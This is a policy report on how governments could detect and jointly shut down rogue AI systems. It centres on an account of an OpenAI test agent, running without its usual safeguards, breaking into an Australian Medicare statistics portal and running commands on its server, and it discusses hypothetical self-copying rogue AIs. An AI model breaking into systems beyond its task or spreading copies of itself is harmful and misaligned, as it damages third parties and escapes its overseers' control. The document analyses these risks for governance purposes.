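The Australian agency published its advice without knowing that an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government system. On June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), OpenAI was testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

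The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It found a way to run commands on the website's server without a password, read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept access to the system.

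Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August while searching the records of billions of earlier runs because of the Hugging Face attack. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's website, on September 10.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 11 | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
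| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| September 11 | Staff read the email | 85 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach | 93 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| September 24 | The government tells the public | 98 |

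TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date of discovery, while the released documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12. The September 22 date is less certain because it comes from *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), on Bot Mutiny, a blog that relays reporting by the Guardian.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, and criticized it for writing to a public mailbox. The mailbox was for tips about security flaws, and staff checked it once a day. OpenAI said it had spent the month between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met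 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, but the government received no formal notice until September 10.

News of the breach took 93 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to write to Australia, and the Australian government took nine more to pass on the warning. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have saved only about 27 of those days. Shortening the other 66 would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and Australia to detect the intrusion itself or pass on the warning faster.

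Australia was in the position of country D in the five-country example. It could close the portal but not switch off the agent, which presumably ran on machines abroad. By September the agent was no longer running, so containment meant repairing the flaw. Services Australia began strengthening the system within four days of receiving the email, and the Australian Signals Directorate then joined the investigation.

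The same delays would be very dangerous if an AI were spreading. Staff opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. By then, a rogue AI that doubled its copies every 12 hours, as in the earlier example, would have eight times as many. Services Australia then spent four days, including a weekend, confirming that the reported flaw was real. It was sensible to check, since anyone could have sent the email, but four days would be far too long in an emergency.

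The case is weaker evidence of how the two sides would behave in a crisis. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Marles calling the effects "relatively minor," and the portal held combined statistics rather than personal records. OpenAI might have phoned a minister if its agent had disabled a hospital. But someone first has to recognize that an incident is serious, and the June alert at OpenAI shows that staff can get this wrong.

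### Making companies report incidents

On November 10, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government plans a regulator that can test AI models and impose large penalties. The government will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent its AI from causing certain harms. These measures do not yet require OpenAI to report future breaches. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review recommends that officials consider a reporting deadline but sets no rule or start date.

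Tougher penalties could make companies slower to report, because a developer that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet until its lawyers have finished their work. The Australian plan tries to avoid this by giving some protection to companies that report promptly.

Australia prohibits computer intrusion, so existing law might already cover such a breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, as saying that policymakers should consider enforcing current laws before writing new ones. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. They therefore never tested whether current laws apply to an AI agent whose developer did not intend the break-in.

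The European Union already requires some incident reports. OpenAI filed one after a group of its agents took over a German website, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the European rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the July attack. The Lieu bill may not cover that model either, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

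Prompt reports from companies also make communication between governments more useful. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before it told Australia. Governments with an incident channel, like the one the United States and China announced in September, can pass on a warning only after one of them has received it.

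## Historical comparisons: how states have dismantled weapons and taken down computer networks together

Governments have destroyed missiles in front of each other's inspectors, put uranium centrifuges into monitored storage, partly disabled a reactor site and seized a criminal network's servers in a joint operation. But no two rival governments have yet switched off AI hardware under an agreement. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, cites several arms-control agreements as precedents. He claims only that "there are similar things that exist," and warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be easy.

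| Case | What went out of use | Who checked | Time taken | How it could be undone | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 2,692 missiles, destroyed | American and Soviet inspectors | 3 years | By building new missiles | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | About 1,400 deployed missiles and bombers | American and Russian inspectors | 7 years | Partly by reusing stored warheads | It expired in 2009, and its last successor in 2026 |
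| Iran nuclear agreement | About 13,000 centrifuges, stored; one reactor core, disabled | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 6 months for most of it | By reinstalling the centrifuges | The United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Yongbyon, North Korea | A reactor and two fuel plants, partly disabled | American specialists and the IAEA | About a year, unfinished | By repairing the plants | North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009 |
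| Emotet | Several hundred criminal servers | Police, each in their own country | A few days, after a long investigation | By setting up new servers | The network returned within 10 months |

### Missiles destroyed under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By the deadline of June 1, 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, which left neither country with any of the banned missiles.

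Inspectors first counted the missiles at each declared site. Crews then blew up unarmed missiles and burned their stages, or cut them in half and severed the wings and tails. American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, by May 1991 the Americans had made more than 400 inspections of Soviet sites and missiles, and the Soviets had made more than 230 of American ones. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year and keep inspectors at certain missile factories for up to 13 years.

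The United States and the Soviet Union spent twice as long negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as they did destroying the missiles it banned. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes how the two governments agreed in September 1981 to start formal talks, and how the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983. The two sides held no talks on these missiles in 1984 and signed the treaty in December 1987. Meanwhile, NATO went ahead with its plan to place 572 new American missiles in Western Europe, which gave Moscow something to gain from a ban. A government that wanted an AI agreement might have to keep building data centers while it negotiated, so that it too had something to give up.

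The INF Treaty didn't cover nuclear warheads. Crews removed them before destroying the missiles, and each country could put them into other weapons. The physicist Frank von Hippel called this "a definite omission" in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit : Warheads to Survive Treaty's Ratification*. The United States had made 400 warheads for its banned cruise missile, and Kristensen reports that once they became redundant, they stayed in military warehouses from then on. When Trump announced in 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, former officials suggested that the same warhead could arm a new missile, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Existing Nuke Warheads Might Fit Bill for New INF-Range Missile, Ex-Officials Say* (2018).

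An agreement that dismantled AI chips but left the model weights on storage drives would have the same gap. The weights would be harmless without chips, as the warheads were without missiles or bombers to carry them. But a government that later rebuilt its data centers could load the old weights instead of spending months training a new model.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The US director of national intelligence later said he thought Russia had developed a mobile missile with a prohibited range by combining the results of two kinds of permitted test. The treaty allowed Russia to test a missile at ranges beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and at shorter ranges from a mobile launcher. An AI developer could similarly try to divide a prohibited training run into several experiments, each below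 the limit.

Russia first denied that the missile existed, then admitted that it existed but denied that it could fly that far. The right to inspect had expired in 2001, so the two sides could not settle the dispute through routine on-site inspections. Three rounds of talks in 2019 failed, and the United States withdrew that August. It also complained that China, which was not a party, could build such missiles freely. During the treaty's 31 years, neither country rebuilt the force it had destroyed.

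### START I and the warheads it left alone

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) limited long-range nuclear weapons without banning them. Each side could keep up to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. In the seven years after the treaty entered into force in December 1994, the United States cut its deployed missiles and bombers from 1,838 to 1,238, and the former Soviet states cut theirs from 1,956 to a projected 1,140, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001).

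In those seven years, American inspectors made 335 visits and Russian inspectors made 243, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. Each side gave the other a full list of its missiles, bombers and related sites every six months. The treaty also banned encrypting the data that missiles transmit during test flights, so that each country could follow the other's tests from a distance.

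START's counting rules focused on things inspectors could check. A bomber equipped only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty "did not require destruction of a single nuclear warhead," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *20th anniversary of START*. The compute thresholds in the AI drafts involve a similar compromise, because inspectors can count chips and calculate how much training they allow but cannot measure how dangerous a model is.

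START I survived the collapse of one of its parties. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing, which left nuclear weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. All four joined the treaty, and all but Russia gave up their warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, notes that the United States and Russia continued to cut their arsenals after reaching the treaty's limits. They apparently wanted fewer weapons anyway, so the treaty required little that they were unwilling to do. Governments that wanted more AI computing every year would be much more tempted to cheat on a treaty that limited it.

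START I expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, expired on February 5, 2026, leaving Russia and the United States without limits on their long-range arsenals for the first time in decades. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reports that Trump wanted a new deal that included China. China refused to negotiate because it had an estimated 600 warheads, while the other two had around 4,000 each.

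China could give the same answer about AI chips. It has far less AI computing capacity than the United States, so a freeze at current levels would make the American lead permanent. Equal limits would require the United States to give up far more hardware than China. The Soviet Union accepted a similarly unequal cut in 1987, but only after six years of bargaining and a change of leader.

### Iran's stored centrifuges and concrete-filled core

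In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The agreement mainly concerned centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to increase its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The uranium can fuel a power station at low concentrations of this isotope and a bomb at high ones. Centrifuges resemble AI chips more than missiles do, because the same machine has civilian and military uses.

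The Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* explains that Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104. It could use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, to no more than 3.67%. Crews did most of the work in the six months after the agreement. They finished the last removals, at the underground Fordow plant, in January 2017, just inside the one-year deadline (Amano, 2017, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal*).

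Iran could store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. According to the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), it kept them in Hall B of the enrichment plant at Natanz, where the agency monitored them continuously. The working centrifuges were in the same plant. Inspectors could visit daily on request, and electronic seals transmitted their status to the agency.

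Workers did more to disable other equipment. They removed the rotors and electrical systems from one group of centrifuges and injected epoxy resin into the pipes. At Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, they removed the calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel channels, and filled its openings with concrete. The ruined vessel stayed in Iran (IAEA, 2016).

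The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The inspections had worked, but the Trump administration objected to the deal's terms, including the expiry dates on its main limits. Iran stayed within the limits for about 14 months, hoping that European governments could make up for renewed American sanctions. It then began to exceed the limits. It reinstalled advanced centrifuges from storage, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

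The Arak reactor was much slower to recover, and Iran still hadn't started it when Israel bombed it in June 2025. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said Iran had secretly bought spare tubes to replace the ones it was filling with concrete. If he was telling the truth, inspectors correctly confirmed that one set was destroyed but didn't know about the other. Iran had no finished reactor to put the spares in, which may explain the delay better than the concrete does.

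A suspended AI data center would be easier to restart than Natanz. Its chips would still be in their racks, connected to power and cooling, so nobody would have to bring them out of a storage hall or install new pipes. Moving the chips to sealed storage at another site would give more warning of a restart. Storing them abroad would give even more, because a government would first have to get them back.

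Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged its older enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has since kept inspectors out of all the bombed sites and a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2025. Another war, which began on February 28, 2026, damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

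Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent for military strikes on prohibited AI projects. Seventeen months later, the outside world knew less about what remained of the program than it had under the nuclear agreement. An attack on a data center could destroy thousands of chips but leave inspectors unable to find the rest.

### The return of Yongbyon

North Korea made plutonium for its nuclear weapons at Yongbyon, about 90 kilometers north of Pyongyang. In 2007, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it promised to shut the site down and then disable it in exchange for fuel oil and diplomatic concessions. The IAEA confirmed the shutdown in July. Disabling the plants went further than switching them off but stopped short of dismantling them. From November, American specialists at the site worked on 11 steps meant to make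 a restart take about a year.

North Korea completed eight of the steps. In June 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. It then quarreled with the United States over how inspectors would check its account of its past nuclear work, and stopped the disabling work in August. It resumed in October, after Washington removed it from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea expelled the inspectors for good in April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned its launch of a rocket.

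Later that year, North Korea announced that it had extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods. Workers had been unloading the rods as one of the disabling steps, but the rods had stayed at Yongbyon. The reactor restarted in 2013 without its cooling tower, because North Korea had built another cooling system that used river water.

The demolition was the most convincing step on television but did little to prevent a restart. Shipping the rods out of the country would have done more, since they were the quickest source of new plutonium. A government that dismantled a data center could likewise demolish the building on camera and keep the chips, which are more valuable and easier to move. Inspectors would therefore care most about where the chips went.

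North Korea had also been working on a second route to a bomb. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, in a building that had been part of the fuel plant. It had installed the machines after the inspectors left, but it must have developed or bought the technology while still negotiating about plutonium. The disabling agreement slowed work at the plants North Korea had declared, but gave no assurance that it had no others.

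### Police action against Emotet

Emotet was a network of infected computers, or botnet. Its operators emailed attachments that installed their software when opened. They sold other criminals access to the infected computers, which those criminals used for theft and extortion. The US Justice Department estimated that Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in less than a year.

In January 2021, police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over the several hundred servers that controlled Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers. The European agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated the operation, and each country used its own legal powers. Acting together mattered because the operators could have used any remaining servers to move the network elsewhere. After the takeover, infected computers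 contacted the police instead of the criminals. In April, the police used this connection to send the computers a file that removed Emotet.

Of these cases, this takedown most resembles an emergency shutdown of a rogue AI. The police faced software running in many countries on machines whose owners had not agreed to host it. No treaty body had to inspect anything, and no government had to send officers across a border. But investigators first spent a long time mapping the servers, and they would not have had that time against an AI that doubled its copies every 12 hours, as in the earlier example.

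The Emotet botnet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of it on computers TrickBot had already infected. Some of the people behind Emotet were still free, and although the police had seized or redirected its old hardware, they could not confiscate every copy of its software. The same problem would arise with model weights. Emotet needed people to rebuild it, but a capable rogue AI with one surviving copy might be able to rebuild its own network.

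The eight governments also gave up nothing by shutting down Emotet, since none of them owned it or earned money from it. In the illustrative model, G was therefore zero, and any risk was a reason to stop. All eight were on friendly terms, and neither Russia nor China took part. The operation is good evidence that police forces can act together against a shared criminal target, but it provides little evidence about whether the United States and China would close data centers that each regards as a source of national power.

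A rogue AI could combine the two situations. A copy might be running in a large Chinese data center that also serves banks and government offices. China would want the criminal software removed as much as other countries would, but it might refuse to cut power to the building or tell Americans which machines were infected. States would probably agree to remove one program more often than they would agree to close a site.

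### Why the cases cannot give a success rate

These cases are too selective to show that such agreements usually work for a while and then fail. All of them got as far as destroying, storing or seizing something. They don't include negotiations that collapsed earlier or proposals that no government took up.

The success rate of American and Russian treaties on long-range weapons depends on which attempts are counted. START I and New START both entered into force with inspections, so counting only those two gives a perfect record. START II never entered into force, and consultations on a START III ended without result in 2000. Including them lowers the record to two successes in four attempts. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 did take effect, but NTI notes that it had no provisions for verification. Adding it makes the record three out of five if it is considered a success and two out of five if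 not.

Whether a case counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. The Iran agreement looked like a working example of verified limits on equipment with civilian uses in 2017, but by 2026 it looked like an example of how quickly a change of government can destroy such an agreement. These cases can show what is possible and what went wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate the odds that an AI agreement would succeed.

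### Ownership and money

Scher acknowledges several differences between AI and the weapons that earlier treaties covered. Governments own nuclear weapons, while companies own most AI hardware. When Gorbachev agreed to destroy the SS-20 missile, he could order his own army to do it. An American president who agreed to close data centers would have to deal with owners who could sue, lobby Congress and demand compensation.

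Other treaties already cover private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), privately manufactured refrigerants and propellants that were damaging the ozone layer. Scher uses the Protocol as a precedent but notes that the CFC industry was small. In August 2025 he compared the CFC market, which he put at around $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. He guesses that the AI industry is very roughly 30 times larger than the CFC industry.

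His comparison is loose because it sets one industry's sales against one company's share value, but the direction is clear enough. CFC makers could also sell substitutes, which reduced their losses. Companies that had spent tens of billions of dollars on chips would have no comparable replacement to sell during a halt.

AI chips also far outnumber the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty. The two superpowers destroyed two to three missiles a day over three years, which gave inspectors time to watch each one. Destroying the world's roughly 20 million AI chips in the same time would mean destroying about 18,000 a day. Industrial shredders could probably manage this, but inspectors would have to match each chip to a register before it was shredded.

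### Civilian use

In their essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reject a simple comparison with arms control because civilian and military AI are often identical. An inspector who sees an SS-20 missile knows what it is for, but can't tell what a rack of chips is for by looking at it. Scher accepts much of this and adds that more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, so a treaty cannot simply ban the harmful kind and keep the beneficial kind.

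The draft treaty would leave most chips running and limit what people do with them. Scher compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets countries use nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. The Iran agreement is probably the better example, because it limited both the number of centrifuges and how Iran could run them. Inspectors confirmed for several years that Iran was keeping to both limits. That weakens Vaynman and Volpe's objection, since the IAEA could check that Iran was enriching uranium to no more than 3.67% without knowing its intentions.

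The limits on Iran's nuclear program gave other governments time to react. American officials calculated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb if it broke the deal. A large AI data center could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within hours and complete a frontier training run within months, so a permitted data center could be turned to prohibited use much faster than Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz could.

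### Aging chips and copied models

AI chips become obsolete within a few years, while warheads left over from the INF Treaty were still candidates for use on a new missile three decades later. Storage therefore seems safer for chips than for weapons, because a government that took its chips back after five years would have outdated hardware.

Stored chips fall behind only if somebody makes better ones in the meantime. If an agreement also stops new production, the stored chips will still be among the best in the world, and they may become more useful as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, a stockpile that needs 90 days to train a certain model today would need 10 days in two years. Governments therefore have a reason to prefer destroying chips to storing them if they doubt that a ban on research would hold.

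Nuclear treaties offer the least help with the problem of copying, because an AI model, unlike a warhead, can be duplicated by sending a file. Information about weapons is a closer parallel. Scher cites the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain nuclear research secret from the moment someone thinks of it, as a precedent for restricting AI research. He describes the law as extreme and controversial.

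He also mentions *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case that tested this law. The US government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case several months later, after others had published similar information. The government had used the law to delay one publisher, but it could not recall what was already in print. Any government trying to recall published model weights would have the same problem.

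Britain's Cabinet Office objects that closing infrastructure would not stop someone from hosting the same model elsewhere. The Emotet case suggests that this is true, but that a shutdown can still be worthwhile. The operators came back, but the police had protected more than a million computers for most of a year. A delay would not be enough if a single copy of a model could cause irreversible harm.

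### Whether governments see a shared danger

Scher also identifies a difference that would make an agreement on AI easier. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but he argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its owner along with everyone else. Governments that accepted this argument would see a prohibited training run roughly as the eight countries saw Emotet, as a shared threat.

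He concedes that most people don't yet see AI as they see chemical or nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a country with sole access to superintelligence to dominate its rivals, which assumes the country could control it. Leaders who believe this will treat their data centers as the Soviet Union treated its missiles, and will want an equal concession for each one they close.

Scher and colleagues respond to this lack of agreement with their staged approach, which they say is closer to how arms control has developed in the past. The INF Treaty partly supports this claim. Its inspections became the model for those of START I, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, and START I covered far more important weapons. But the American and Soviet governments had feared each other's missiles for decades before they signed either treaty, and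 they always agreed that the missiles were dangerous, even when they disagreed about how many each should have.

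## The diplomatic record: what governments have agreed and refused

The United States and the Soviet Union took six years to get from a shared fear of missiles to a treaty. Governments have so far signed declarations on AI, opened talks and promised to set up a warning line. None of the main texts requires a government to switch off an AI system or close a data center.

### The Seoul "kill switch"

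At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to define thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. News reports said the companies had agreed to a "kill switch", but the document doesn't contain the term.

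The promise mainly concerns what a company does before it builds or releases a model. A company that found an intolerable risk in a model already in service would presumably have to withdraw it, but the commitments set no deadline for this. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The commitments are voluntary and give no government the right to order a shutdown or inspect a data center. OpenAI had signed them two years before June 2026, when its staff decided that a hacking test could continue after a security alert.

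### Two accounts of one agreement

The United States and China held official talks on AI risks in Geneva a week before the Seoul summit, but their present dialogue dates from 2026. After Trump's state visit in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed it on September 20, a few days before Xi came to Washington. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent describes plans for an "incident line" and for protocols for deciding which dangers matter most, such as uncontrollable agents or hackers not working for any government.

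Each government published its own account of the summit. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, September 25. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The table compares their coverage of AI. The American wording comes from Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which appears to reprint the fact sheet.

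| Subject | American text, from Tulsa Today | Chinese text, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both leaders agreed to use | AI, with no mention of an agreement on terms |
| The talks | The two countries "established" an SI Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
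| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a communication channel for SI incidents | They agree to establish one for AI incidents |

The difference in names is probably harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But if the two sides never write a definition, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that an ordinary AI agent was not "super intelligence".

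The matching parts matter more, but they commit the governments only to meeting again to exchange views and to setting up a channel at an unstated date. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. Taken literally, the agreement would allow both governments to comply without ever sending a warning.

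According to the Chinese text, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued these steps because working groups could keep disputes from escalating, even though the summit brought no major breakthrough. The two countries may therefore end up with two lines of communication. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network, officials would have to know which line to use, or use both and send consistent messages.

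### What November produced

In a speech on November 10, Bessent gave a fuller account of the channel, describing it as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Shared testing methods could make a later agreement easier, because a government that thinks the danger is small can block one, and governments that test models in the same way are more likely to reach similar estimates of the danger. But either government could still allow the release of a model that had failed the tests.

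Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Neither report lists any specific guardrails. In the Chinese account relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called only for more communication and coordination on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in the announcements.

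Bessent made the most specific claim on November 20. He told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide, for example, which actions count as major.

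An earlier understanding, from November 2024, was narrower but firmer. Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. Neither understanding has much to do with shutting down data centers, since a general could approve every operation an AI system proposed and still have no way to turn the system off.

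The two governments had also committed to another session of the Dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report on the preparations, gives the date as November 27. It describes the session as separate from the presidents' meeting and says officials were preparing it as part of the trade talks. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th and, if they did, what they agreed. A missed meeting would be a bad sign, because the November session is the only dated AI commitment in either government's text.

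### What a working channel needs

A telephone line is easy to install, but the channel would require more than that. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI said nothing about the Medicare breach for a month, which shows why such rules are needed.

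The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. The Lieu bill would create one with a 15-day limit, which is far too long for a spreading AI. An AI that doubled its copies every 12 hours, as in the earlier example, could double 30 times in 15 days, enough in theory to turn one copy into a billion. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but it did not design those rules for an AI that escapes from its developer.

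The two governments would also need a threshold for notifying each other, and the proposals differ. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. At the talks before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, Stan reports. The three thresholds would give different results:

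| Incident | Unauthorized access | Serious harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads internal files on a public statistics website | Warn | No warning | Probably no warning |
| An AI attack shuts down a hospital | Warn | Warn | Depends on the scale |
| An AI copies itself to thousands of foreign computers but has damaged nothing | Warn | No warning yet | Depends on how officials judge it |

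A threshold based on harm would miss the last case, when an early warning would be most valuable, while one based on access would catch it but could produce too many notices for anyone to read carefully. Technical staff could exchange minor reports routinely and alert political leaders only to the worst incidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

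*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, describes the agenda in more detail than either government's text. The outlet had spoken to people involved in the negotiations. The article proposes that the two sides agree on grades of risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what happens to a party that fails to report. If Chinese officials want penalties for failing to report, they are asking for more than the September texts contain. The article says the negotiators left specific issues for November because they had very little time in September.

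Triolo thinks the line would need dedicated technical staff to answer it, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. The September channel came out of talks led by a finance minister and a vice premier who handles trade. They can reach their presidents, but neither runs a cybersecurity agency or a data center, so an alert would have to pass quickly from their offices to people who could find the affected machines.

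Warnings can also give away secrets. To help China block a rogue AI, American officials might have to describe the software flaw it was exploiting, which Chinese hackers could then use against unpatched American computers. Triolo said the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The two sides could agree beforehand on a short first message giving the time, the affected networks and how to recognize the AI, with details to follow. That would be enough for the receiving country to start isolating machines.

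The recipient of a hotline message also has to believe it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche called a hotline a step in the right direction, but thought it unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that AI agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes LaRoche and also the investor Stephen Wu, who thinks the two most important details are how an incident is defined and "who sits at each end."

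### A duty to warn and a duty to stop

Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone," the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. In 1971 the two countries signed an agreement on accidents that required them to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.

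The 1971 agreement therefore contained a duty to warn and a duty to stop, but the United States and China have agreed only to set up the line. The September texts contain nothing like an AI version of the 1971 rule, which might require a state whose company developed an escaped system to halt the copies under the company's control, and a state hosting other copies to isolate them once it receives a credible warning.

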